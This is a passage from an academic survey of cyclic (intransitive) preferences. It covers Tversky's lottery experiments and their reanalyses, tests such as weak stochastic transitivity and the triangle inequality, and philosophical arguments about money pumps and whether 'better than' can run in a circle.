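Tversky proved that this model almost always allows cycles. When options differ in three or more respects, the person's preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every f is linear, so that a gap twice as large always counts for twice as much. In that case, adding up the differences between two options gives the same result as comparing their separate totals. With two respects, the two functions need not be linear, but they must be the same apart from a change of units. With only one respect, there is never a cycle.

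It can be impossible to tell from someone's choices whether she weighs every difference or ignores small ones. In Tversky's lotteries, she might count each 25-cent step in the prize as 1 and a gap of k steps of 1/24 in the chance of winning as 0.4k². Gaps of one, two, three and four steps then count as 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the prize, and as 0.4, 1.6, 3.6 and 6.4 for the chance. The prize counts for more when two lotteries are one or two steps apart, and the chance counts for more when they are three or four steps apart. In all ten pairs, she makes the same choice as someone who ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning.

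The way people explain their choices sometimes suggests that they weigh one feature against another. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, quote a participant in a 1977 repeat of Tversky's experiment who justified a choice by comparing the fall in the chance of winning with the rise in the payoff. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed five experiments with these lotteries and found that a weighing model described about a fifth of the participants better than a threshold model did.

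Regret theory, which David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, gives one reason why large gaps might carry disproportionate weight. People choosing under uncertainty know they may later compare what they got with what the other option would have given them. In the theory, they compare the two options' outcomes in each possible state of the world, multiply each result by the probability of that state, and add up the products.

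Suppose the columns of the food table stand for states. The snack eater has to order now for tomorrow afternoon, when she is equally likely to be hungry, worried about her weight or craving sugar, and the scores show how much she would like each snack in each state. Every snack has an average score of 2, so if the scores are her utilities, expected utility theory implies that she is indifferent between them. But if she chooses the hot dog over chocolate and then craves sugar, she misses out by 2 points, and her regret may outweigh the pleasure of being 1 point better off in each of the other two states. If a gap of 2 counts as 3 and a gap of 1 still counts as 1, she prefers chocolate to the hot dog, popcorn to chocolate and the hot dog to popcorn.

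The decision theorist Peter Fishburn gives an example with money. Four bets pay different amounts depending on which of four equally likely states occurs:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Bet 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Bet 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Bet 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

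Every bet offers the same four prizes with the same probabilities, so according to the standard theory they are equally good. But Bet 1 pays $1,000 more than Bet 2 in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth, and the same is true of Bet 2 against Bet 3, Bet 3 against Bet 4, and Bet 4 against Bet 1. Someone who wants whichever bet will probably pay more will prefer each bet to the next, and Bet 4 to Bet 1. Someone who dreads missing out on $3,000 will have the reverse preferences, which also form a cycle.

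### Shortcuts and real comparisons

If the snack eater knows the scores but only counts advantages, she ignores how large each advantage is. She prefers the hot dog to chocolate without considering that chocolate's lead in sweetness is larger than any lead the hot dog has. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that people can trade one respect off against another, and are more inclined to do so once they realise they are in a cycle they want to escape. But trading off may not tell her which preference to give up. If she adds the scores in the food table, each snack gets 6, and she becomes indifferent among all three. If she knows only how the snacks rank in each respect, counting leaves out nothing she knows.

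People can have a good reason to ignore small differences. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so he ignores gaps of up to three points and goes by experience instead. Bar-Hillel and Margalit supply three candidates with IQs of 115, 117 and 120, who have seven, three and no years of experience respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. Each decision seems sensible, but they form a cycle because the gaps of two and three points that he ignores add up to a gap of five, which he does not ignore.

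In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants and showed one of them that his choices were intransitive. "I must have made a mistake somewhere," the student said. When Tversky explained the threshold rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably used it. Since he approved of the rule but thought the intransitive choices were a mistake, it would be hasty to conclude that his cycle reflected what he valued.

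A cycle that comes from weighing everything is harder to dismiss. Edward quotes an earlier version of Thoma's example of the three flats in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*. Flat A has 40 square metres, a garden view and a five-minute commute. Flat B has 70 square metres, a view of a lake and woods, and an hour's commute. Flat C has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a half-hour commute. She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its commute and view. She says that in each case the advantages outweigh the drawback, though an observer might suppose that she is only counting, since each preferred flat is better in two respects out of three. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that someone who weighs differences unevenly in this way can be rational.

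But uneven weighing doesn't always express a value. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that the perceived size of a difference is typically not proportional to its real size. A large gap in sweetness may get disproportionate weight because it looks striking when the snacks are side by side, or because the snack eater would really mind missing out on the sweeter one. The same formula describes both cases, but she cares about the comparison itself only in the second.

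Sometimes a person cares only about how the options compare with each other. Edward describes a princess who has to choose between two of three princes and wants whichever would win a boxing match between them. Prince A has always beaten B, B has always beaten C, and C has always beaten A. She has overlooked nothing, and her preferences form a cycle because the boxing results do.

An observer could ask a person to price each option separately, which would put the options in order, but Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that this can hide a real cycle. If the snack eater's cycle came from a shortcut, her prices might well be a better guide to what she values. The princess could price each prince too, but not by her own standard, because that requires the princes to box each other.

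## Whether people really have cyclic preferences

Someone who affirms all three of her snack rankings in one sitting plainly has a cycle. Experimenters usually have less evidence, because they offer people two options at a time, and people often choose differently when they face the same choice again. A person who takes chocolate over popcorn 14 times out of 20 seems to favour chocolate, but she took popcorn the other six times. If her choices form a cycle, her preferences may be cyclic, or the cycle may result from this variation.

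Some of the variation is noise. Suppose she always ranks a hot dog first, chocolate second and popcorn third, but takes the wrong snack in one choice out of ten. If she chooses once from each of the three pairs, her choices will form a circle 9 per cent of the time, usually because her only mistake was between the hot dog and the popcorn. If she chose at random, they would form a circle 25 per cent of the time. So a single circle of choices is weak evidence of a preference cycle.

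She may also rank the snacks differently on different days. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. She teaches in three different buildings during the week and always picks whichever place is nearer. As a result, two thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. The student, who doesn't know the reason, begins to doubt her rationality.

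### Two tests for repeated choices

Write p(a, b) for the probability that a person chooses a when she is offered a and b. Tversky tested for a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

if p(a, b) ≥ ½ and p(b, c) ≥ ½, then p(a, c) ≥ ½.

This treats whatever she chooses more often as what she prefers. That is reasonable if she has one fixed ranking and random influences are equally likely to push her either way. It goes wrong if her ranking changes. Suppose the snack eater holds each of these rankings a third of the time:

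- hot dog, chocolate, popcorn
- chocolate, popcorn, hot dog
- popcorn, hot dog, chocolate

She chooses the hot dog over chocolate two thirds of the time, because it is higher in the first and third rankings. She chooses chocolate over popcorn just as often, because of the first and second rankings, and popcorn over the hot dog just as often, because of the second and third. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore requires her to choose the hot dog over popcorn at least half the time, but she does so only a third of the time. She fails the test even though her preferences are transitive whenever she chooses. This is Condorcet's voting paradox again, with her rankings on different days in place of the voters.

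Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test that allows for such changes, called the triangle inequality:

p(a, b) + p(b, c) − p(a, c) ≤ 1.

To see why the test works, suppose we count 1 for each of the three preferences she holds on a single occasion and 0 for each she doesn't. If she prefers a to b and b to c, transitivity means she also prefers a to c, so the left-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the total can't exceed 1. Since the total never exceeds 1 on any occasion, its average can't either. The snack eater with three rankings scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and just passes. When people have to choose from every pair and there are at most five options, choice probabilities can come from a mixture of transitive rankings exactly when every three options pass this test, however we label them.

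The tests can also disagree the other way round. A second adviser in the same story chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no timetable could make him choose like this if he always went to the nearest place.

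Even someone with transitive preferences can fail the triangle inequality. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani 2024) gives an example adapted from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. A person has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes in 5 per cent of her choices between neighbouring options, but in 25 per cent of those between the best option and the worst. Her score is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, so she fails. The best and the worst can be harder to compare than neighbours when each is much better than the other in some respect, although we would expect them to be easier.

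A real cycle can also pass the test. If the snack eater has the food cycle every day but takes the snack she likes less a third of the time, she will follow the cycle in two thirds of her choices from each pair, exactly as often as she would with the three changing rankings. No test based only on how often she chooses each snack can tell the two cases apart.

### Eight students, reanalysed for half a century

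The best-known evidence for cycles comes from Tversky's five lotteries, in which a better chance of winning goes with a smaller prize. In a first session with 18 students, he looked for those who mostly took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring lotteries but the better chance when choosing between the two extremes, a and e. He invited back only the eight who did. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, and after each session played one of the chosen lotteries for real money.

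One of the eight participants chose a over c 14 times and c over e 12 times, but chose e over a 17 times. Tversky concluded that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance could explain.

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics. Tversky had measured how much worse the data fit when transitivity was required, and compared that difference with what chance alone would produce. But for a student whose choices form a circle, the closest transitive probabilities tend to lie at the edge of what the requirement allows, with one at exactly ½, and the standard formula for the effect of chance doesn't apply there. After correcting for this, Iverson and Falmagne found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

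Regenwetter and colleagues then asked whether each student could have been switching between transitive rankings. Six of the eight students' choice frequencies broke the triangle inequality, but only one violation was clear, and another was borderline. The student who chose e over a 17 times scored 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15 on those three lotteries, but a violation of that size could easily arise by chance with 20 choices per pair. The student with the clear violation chose a over d 12 times, d over e all 20 times, and e over a 15 times, which gives 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35. Regenwetter and colleagues also pointed out that Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag, on average, about one person in 18 even if nobody had a cycle.

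In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed the same choices using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight students, and against the triangle inequality for three. These counts were much higher than before because the earlier tests rejected transitivity only if the data were very improbable under it, whereas Bayes factors favour whichever model predicts the choices better, including one that allows cycles.

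In the most recent count, a 2024 reanalysis using more accurate methods than were available in 1985, Ranyard and colleagues found that three of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. They also compared the transitive models with models in which people weigh differences or ignore small ones. A model that produces cycles had the most support for six of the students, though the support was weak for one of the six.

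| Analysis of the eight students | What it tested | Number against transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | The same, with corrected statistics | 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | Triangle inequality | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | Both conditions, with Bayes factors | 6 and 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024 | Weak stochastic transitivity, with newer methods | 3 |
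| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024 | Which model has most support | 6 |

The last figure needs some care because the models that won have only two or three adjustable numbers and suit exactly this kind of lottery, while the transitive conditions allow a vast range of choice patterns. A correct prediction raises a model's Bayes factor more when it is more specific, so part of the winning margin reflects how vague the transitive alternatives are. Still, the choices of three of the eight students are hard to explain as switching between transitive rankings, and two of those three students also failed, or nearly failed, the test that is lenient towards transitivity.

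Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students whom they had not preselected. They updated Tversky's prizes to between $22.40 and $28.00 and added two sets of lotteries, one with equal average payouts and one with prizes such as sandwiches, coffees and film rentals. Each student chose 20 times from every pair. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both sets of cash lotteries, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes.

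They also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled data from groups of people and found only four significant violations, about what chance would produce. But pooling can hide some people's cycles, because other people's choices may cancel them out, so the result for individuals is more informative. In simulations, their test detected about 77 per cent of violations drawn at random from all possible ones. It would detect a smaller share of mild cycles, and it can't detect a cycle in someone who departs from it a third of the time or more.

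### What response times add

Because frequencies can't separate a noisy cycle from a mixture of rankings, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also look at how long people take to choose. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option. When they are close to indifferent, they tend to choose slowly and make more mistakes. So if noise produced a circle of choices, at least one of those choices should usually be slow.

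The full method is stricter. Suppose the snack eater takes chocolate over popcorn in 12 choices out of 20. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues check whether chocolate is ahead at every possible time limit, counting only the choices she made within that limit. If chocolate leads five to two within one second, nine to five within two seconds, and stays ahead at all other limits, they infer that she prefers it. If most of her fastest choices were for popcorn, they draw no conclusion, even though she chose chocolate more often overall.

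The reasoning is as follows. Let V be how strongly she favours chocolate at the moment of choosing, with negative values when she favours popcorn. V varies from one occasion to the next, and her underlying preference is its average, which equals

∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds.

If stronger preferences always produce faster choices, V is above s exactly when she chooses chocolate within some time limit, and below −s exactly when she chooses popcorn within the same limit. So the bracket is chocolate's lead at that limit. If the lead is never negative and sometimes positive, the average of V must be positive. The noise can take any form, as long as it averages to zero.

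The method also deals with changing rankings. If the snack eater's ranking each day comes from a utility for each snack, then her average strength of preference for chocolate over popcorn is the average utility of chocolate minus that of popcorn. Average utilities are numbers, so preferences based on them can't form a circle. When the method infers preferences that do form a circle, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no transitive model can explain the data.

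They applied it to two existing experiments. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each among lotteries like Tversky's. In the other, 30 people chose 20 times from each of ten pairs of lotteries while in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at every possible cycle of three or more lotteries.

| | 60 people | 30 people in a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Possible circles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 21% | 15% |
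| Share of these violations made up only of fast choices | 54% | 90% |
| Share of these violations that the full method confirmed as cycles | 19% | 40% |
| Circles where the method could infer every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those circles that were preference cycles | 19% | 14% |

The second row uses a rough standard that counts a choice as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below her median. The third and fifth rows use the full method. Most apparent violations remain undecided, because the method couldn't infer at least one of the preferences involved. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore regard the number of confirmed cycles as a minimum.

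These are percentages of circles, averaged over people, so they don't mean that 19 per cent of people have cyclic preferences. In the larger experiment everyone had at least one confirmed cycle, and in the smaller one the share ranged from none to half. Counting circles can also exaggerate how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who ranks 102 numbered shapes from the largest number to the smallest, except that she prefers the shape numbered 0 to the one numbered 101. She has 100 cycles of three shapes, and would lose all of them by changing her mind about that one pair.

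Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong because the evidence depends on the link between speed and strength of preference. Suppose the snack eater switches between the three transitive rankings, always knows which one she holds, and takes equally long whichever snack she picks. In each pair, the snack she chooses two thirds of the time will then be chosen more often within any time limit, and the method will wrongly classify her preferences as cyclic. A large body of research does support the link, finding that people generally take longer over close decisions, but the method needs it to hold for each person and pair.

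The other difficulty is that the method compares estimated curves directly, without testing whether an option's lead might be due to chance in a small sample. The cycle that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use to illustrate a confirmed violation includes a preference that the person expressed in 12 of 20 choices. Someone who tossed a coin would choose that lottery at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. The people in the scanner also seem to have chosen rather noisily. When one lottery was plainly worse, they took it about 22 per cent of the time. Those who did so more often did not have significantly more cycles, but with 30 people a moderate relationship would be easy to miss.

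### Looking at answers together

Birnbaum objects to judging transitivity from choice frequencies at all, because they don't show which answers a person gave together. If the two snack eaters with identical frequencies each choose once from every pair in a single session, the one whose ranking changes only between sessions will never produce a circle. The one who has a real cycle but errs a third of the time will produce the full circle in about 30 per cent of sessions (8 in 27).

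In his "true and error" model, a person has one set of preferences throughout a session, cyclic or not, and may make mistakes at a different rate for each pair. The experimenter asks every question twice per session. Any contradiction between the two answers counts as a mistake, so the experimenter can estimate how often a person errs from how often she contradicts herself. With an error rate of 10 per cent, she would contradict herself on 18 per cent of repeated questions. If her preferences were transitive, she would give the same cyclic answers twice in a session less than 1 per cent of the time, so someone who does this often probably has cyclic preferences.

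Studies that look at people's answers together have often found few cycles. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* used several sets of lotteries with values in common, so that someone who follows a rule of ignoring small differences should have cycles in more than one set. Only one of 136 people did so in a way the rule could explain, and that person's other choices contradicted the rule. Most people's answers also violated two assumptions behind the usual statistical tests, that each answer is independent of the others and that the chance of giving it stays constant. This is a problem for many reanalyses of Tversky's data, whether they support cyclic preferences or not.

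*Risky decision making* (2016) tried to produce a cycle from a mistake people are known to make. Lottery A pays $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.05. Lottery B is the same but pays $12 instead of $14. Lottery C is like B except that a 0.05 chance of $96 becomes a 0.05 chance of $90. So A is better than B and B is better than C, yet many undergraduates choose C over A. If they also chose A over B and B over C, where the differences are easier to see, their choices would form a cycle. But under the true and error model, very few of them, if any, really had cyclic preferences.

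Birnbaum's later results are less favourable to transitivity. In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported many cycles in choices between lotteries. They had designed the lotteries so that people's choices would form a circle if they always took whichever one was more likely to pay the larger amount. Birnbaum reanalysed their data and still found significant violations of transitivity, though not of the kind their explanation predicted. For *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), Birnbaum then gave people each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, seven of the 22 participants had cyclic preferences at least some of the time. This result is hard to attribute to participants' mistakes, because the method was designed to allow for them.

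Alós-Ferrer and colleagues answer the objection about errors by pointing out that their analysis, like Birnbaum's, allows a different error rate for every pair. That reply is sound, but it doesn't address the problem of small samples, for which Birnbaum's 60 repetitions are a better remedy.

### How common cycles are

Estimates of how many unscreened people have cyclic preferences range from almost none to nearly half. In the Illinois experiment, the figure was one student in 18. Across four repetitions of Tversky's experiment, Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against a mixture of transitive rankings for about a quarter of participants. One reanalysis of the 30 people in the scanner found that models allowing cycles best described seven of them, and another found that such a model fitted 14 well. The second reanalysis used a looser standard, because other models may also fit the same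 person's choices well. For lotteries designed to produce cycles, a quarter to a third of people is a plausible estimate, and even people with cyclic preferences are transitive in most of their comparisons.

Who has cycles seems partly predictable, which counts against explaining all cycles as slips. In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used one set of a person's choices to predict whether she would have cycles in another. They looked for people who favoured the larger prize when the lotteries were close and the better chance when the lotteries were far apart, or the reverse. A model that produces cycles best described two thirds of the people they could make predictions for. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies that suggest age and even drunkenness make little difference.

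Cycles are more common when options are close together. In the experiment with 60 people, the ten most frequent cycles all came from a set of lotteries whose neighbouring prizes differed by $1.27, and none came from a set with gaps of $3.13 to $4.96. People typically made several small trades in one direction and then undid them with one large trade. In the shortest of these cycles, people paid for better odds in small steps and then gave up all of that improvement for a larger prize, which is the opposite direction to the one Tversky predicted.

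How an experimenter displays the options also affects whether people show cyclic preferences. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that used the statistical test Regenwetter and colleagues recommend and still found violations of transitivity, though far fewer when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. This supports Tversky's suggestion that cycles come from comparing options one feature at a time. It also means the same person's preferences may be cyclic under one display but not another.

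Almost all of this evidence concerns lotteries with small prizes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also cite reports of frequent cycles in choices among sound systems, flights and software, and in choices between sums of money at different dates, but they cite weaker evidence of cycles for medical treatments and sexual partners. None of these experiments measured how many people would rank a hot dog, chocolate and popcorn in a circle. An experimenter could find out by offering people the three pairs twice a day for a month. The choice among three flats is harder to study, because a person makes it only once or twice in her life and, if asked repeatedly, would remember her earlier answers. For choices like that, the main evidence of a cycle is that she still affirms all three rankings after someone points out that they conflict.

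## Whether cyclic preferences are irrational

Suppose the snack eater learns that her preferences form a circle and still stands by all three. Philosophers have given two main reasons for thinking she is irrational. One is that a trader could take her money and give her nothing for it. The other is that her preferences commit her to a contradiction about which snack is better.

### Paying to get back to the hot dog

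The snack eater has a hot dog. A vendor offers her popcorn for the hot dog and 10 cents, and she accepts because she prefers popcorn to a hot dog. He then offers chocolate for the popcorn and another 10 cents, and she accepts because she prefers chocolate to popcorn. Finally, he offers a hot dog for the chocolate and another 10 cents, and she accepts because she prefers a hot dog to chocolate. She now has a hot dog again and 30 cents less, and the vendor can repeat the same trades.

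Donald Davidson and two colleagues published the first money-pump example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's version (*Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022), a new professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps between contracts and ends up with the contract he started with.

The story becomes an argument against her preferences only with some premises:

1. Her three preferences stay the same throughout.
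2. For each preference, there is some fee, however small, that she would pay to get the snack she prefers.
3. At each offer, she chooses according to her preference between the outcomes still open to her.
4. It is irrational to pay for something while knowing that one could have kept it for nothing.
5. If a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in one possible situation, it is irrational to have those preferences in any situation.

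Someone with cyclic preferences could protect herself by never paying to trade, so the argument against her needs the premise that she would pay some fee to get what she prefers. Gustafsson thinks that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. The fee needn't be money. If she cares about the size of her hot dog, she could accept a slightly smaller one. If even the smallest coin is too much, the vendor can ask her to accept a small chance of losing a coin.

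Given the last premise, it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a vendor. Gustafsson's reason is that someone's rationality shouldn't depend on the situation she happens to be in. On this view, the imaginary vendor only reveals a flaw that her preferences already have.

A person with a good memory can still lose money this way. When the vendor offers the hot dog back, she can see that accepting would leave her with her original snack and 30 cents less. But she can no longer have the hot dog for free. If she refuses, she keeps the chocolate and has spent 20 cents, and she would rather have the hot dog and have spent 30. Refusing because of her earlier trades would contradict the premise that she chooses only between the outcomes still open to her. She could decline to repeat the cycle, but by then she has lost the 30 cents.

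### Seeing the trades coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who knew what the vendor was planning would stop him. The objection is serious because losing money to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality, as Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight*. A good money-pump argument therefore needs a victim who knows about all the offers in advance.

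Such a person can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. If she had the chocolate, she would pay to swap it for the hot dog. So if she swapped popcorn for chocolate, she would end up with a hot dog and 30 cents less than she started with. She prefers popcorn to a hot dog, so she would keep the popcorn. Knowing this, she pays 10 cents for the popcorn at the first offer and refuses to trade again. She ends up with a snack she prefers to the one she had, and the vendor has not exploited her.

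Rabinowicz found a way round this by making the vendor persistent. The vendor makes exactly three offers, and whenever she refuses one, he repeats it. At the last offer she will accept whatever it is, because nothing comes after it. She can therefore work out what to do at the middle offer:

- If she has popcorn by then, accepting chocolate leads on to a hot dog with 30 cents spent, and refusing leads to chocolate with 20 cents spent. She prefers the hot dog, so she accepts.
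- If she still has the original hot dog, accepting popcorn leads on to chocolate with 20 cents spent, and refusing leads to popcorn with 10 cents spent. She prefers the chocolate, so she accepts.

She will therefore accept the last two offers whether or not she accepts the first. Refusing the first gets her chocolate for 20 cents, and accepting it gets her a hot dog for 30 cents. She accepts all three knowing the outcome, and pays 30 cents for a hot dog she could have kept by refusing them all.

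This reasoning requires her to trust her own future rationality even after acting irrationally. Suppose she expects that if she took the popcorn, she would foolishly refuse everything afterwards. She would then end up with popcorn if she took it, but still get chocolate if she refused it. She prefers chocolate, so she should refuse the popcorn. Her foolish refusals would come only after an irrational choice, and it is hard to see why it would be irrational for her to expect them. Rabinowicz replies that in a short series, she could dismiss one lapse as an isolated mistake.

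Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, proposed a series of offers that avoids the problem. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, explains it using only one-syllable words. In his example, a snack eater has a hot dog, and the vendor asks for his fee first.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
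|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 cents to hear no more offers | Hot dog, 10 cents poorer | He offers chocolate |
| Swap the hot dog for chocolate | Chocolate | He offers popcorn |
| Swap the hot dog for popcorn | Popcorn | Hot dog, nothing spent |

If he offered popcorn, she would take it, since she prefers popcorn to a hot dog. Refusing the chocolate would therefore get her popcorn, and she prefers chocolate to popcorn, so she would take the chocolate. That means refusing to pay would get her chocolate. She prefers a hot dog to chocolate, even if the hot dog costs her 10 cents, so she pays to keep her hot dog.

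In this series, each offer she has reason to accept also ends the trading, so she never has to predict what she would do after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the popcorn offer without having chosen irrationally. She would take the popcorn, and she would have known this when she refused the chocolate. She would therefore have knowingly given up chocolate for popcorn, which she likes less, so her refusal would have been irrational. By the same reasoning, she can't rationally refuse to pay the fee. The only premises added to the original ones are that she knows all the offers in advance, that she reasons backwards about choices she could reach without acting irrationally, and that such a series of offers is possible.

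She might adopt a rule against starting any path that leads to an outcome she would reject if she could choose directly from everything available. Nobody would choose a hot dog for 10 cents when the same hot dog was free, so under this rule she wouldn't pay. Gustafsson replies that the argument against refusing is still as strong as before. He also describes a trap that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose she has a raffle ticket that will win her a hot dog, chocolate or popcorn with equal probability. After the draw, the vendor will offer to exchange whatever she has won for the snack she prefers to it, for 20 cents. She knows she will accept, so keeping the ticket means an equal chance of each snack and 20 cents less. The vendor will not make that offer if she pays him 10 cents now. She pays, although she could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing every offer. The rule can't help her,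 because both of the paths she might realistically take lead to something worse than keeping the ticket for nothing.

*A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the objection about foresight differently, using a modified case and dominance reasoning, which favours an option that is better however things turn out. So foresight alone probably can't protect a person with cyclic preferences from a money pump.

### Whether the loss proves irrationality

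The philosopher Ned McClennen thought she could protect herself by being resolute, which means deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. This plan requires her to refuse the popcorn at the last offer, although she prefers popcorn to a hot dog. Gustafsson objects that if this preference already reflects everything she cares about, including her plans, it is irrational to act against it. And if making the plan changes the preference, she protects herself only by giving up part of the cycle, which does not defend the cycle.

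Rabinowicz doubts McClennen's proposal for a different reason. Sticking to plans takes self-control, which people have to varying degrees, and he thinks a person can decide rationally at each moment without having much of it. He concludes that rational people can sometimes be open to exploitation, a conclusion Gustafsson rejects.

He compares the snack eater to a couple who share money but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers popcorn to a hot dog and a hot dog to chocolate, while her husband prefers chocolate to popcorn. The wife pays to swap a hot dog for popcorn, her husband pays to swap the popcorn for chocolate, and she pays to swap the chocolate for a hot dog. They have paid three fees to end up with the hot dog they started with, yet neither of them has cyclic preferences or has done anything irrational. The comparison is imperfect, because the couple lose money because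 their tastes differ, whereas the snack eater has the same preferences throughout. Rabinowicz notes that a person with cyclic preferences doesn't expect them to change between trades.

His other argument is stronger. We can judge someone's preferences by whether she has good grounds for them, as well as by what happens when she acts on them. If the snack eater had good grounds for all three preferences, the possibility of losing 30 cents would not be enough to make them irrational. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy discusses the reverse problem, that someone can avoid exploitation without fixing whatever is irrational about her preferences. The snack eater could stay away from vendors. A money pump shows that cyclic preferences can lose someone money, but whether they are also irrational depends partly on whether anyone could have good grounds for them.

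### Chocolate when a hot dog was refused

The snack eater could also deny that her preferences are cyclic. She might say that paying for a hot dog she could have kept for free is a different outcome from having an ordinary hot dog and 10 cents less, and that she likes the first outcome less than having chocolate. She would then refuse to pay the vendor's fee.

She could take this further and distinguish chocolate when she refused a hot dog from chocolate when she refused popcorn, and do the same for the other snacks. There would then be six outcomes, and no two of her preferences would share one, so they couldn't form a circle. But whatever a person chose, we could describe the outcomes finely enough to make her choices transitive, and the requirement of transitivity would no longer rule anything out.

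Some fine distinctions are reasonable, though. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him a coward. His preferences are not cyclic, because staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home without being one. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. The philosopher John Broome proposed a similar principle in *Weighing Goods* (1991).

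This principle requires us to decide what it is rational to care about before we can say whether someone's preferences form a cycle. If missing out on chocolate would spoil the hot dog for the snack eater, and she can reasonably mind this, then a hot dog eaten instead of chocolate is a different outcome from one eaten instead of popcorn. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to distinguish between a hot dog and the same hot dog when one could have had something better. That seems too strict in the case of the fee. Many people would mind handing 10 cents to a swindler more than dropping it down a drain, and they are not obviously wrong to.

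### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

Broome's own argument for transitivity is that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean, and "better than" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall". If someone told us that Ann was taller than Beth, Beth taller than Carol, and Carol taller than Ann, we would assume that the speaker had made a mistake. In the same way, if a hot dog is better than chocolate, all things considered, and chocolate is better than popcorn, then a hot dog is better than popcorn.

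This is an argument about which things are better, so it applies to the snack eater only if she judges each snack she prefers to be better than the alternative. That is natural on Hausman's definition of a preference as an evaluation that takes in everything relevant. If she does judge this way, her three judgements can't all be true, and keeping them is like holding contradictory beliefs. Edward reports that the statistician Leonard Savage felt much the same discomfort when he found a cycle in his preferences as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs.

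Someone who merely feels more drawn to one snack than another has made no judgement that could be false. The argument also doesn't apply to the princess who wants whichever prince would win a boxing match, because "would beat in a boxing match" is not the comparative of any adjective. It does apply if she thinks the winner would be the better husband.

Larry Temkin denies that the meaning of "better than" settles whether cyclic preferences are irrational. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), he considers a long series of lives with different amounts of pain. Near one end is a life with two years of terrible torture. The next life has slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long, and most people judge it worse. Each later life is worse than the one before in the same way, until the pain is only an extra mosquito bite every month over an enormously long life. Yet most people judge the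 two years of torture worse than the mosquito bites, so these judgements form a cycle.

Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. When two pains are nearly equal in intensity, the one that lasts much longer is worse, but when one is torture and the other a slight itch, duration hardly matters, because no amount of itching is as bad as torture. If this is right, a life doesn't have a fixed amount of goodness in the way that Ann has a fixed height, and the comparison between "better" and "taller" fails.

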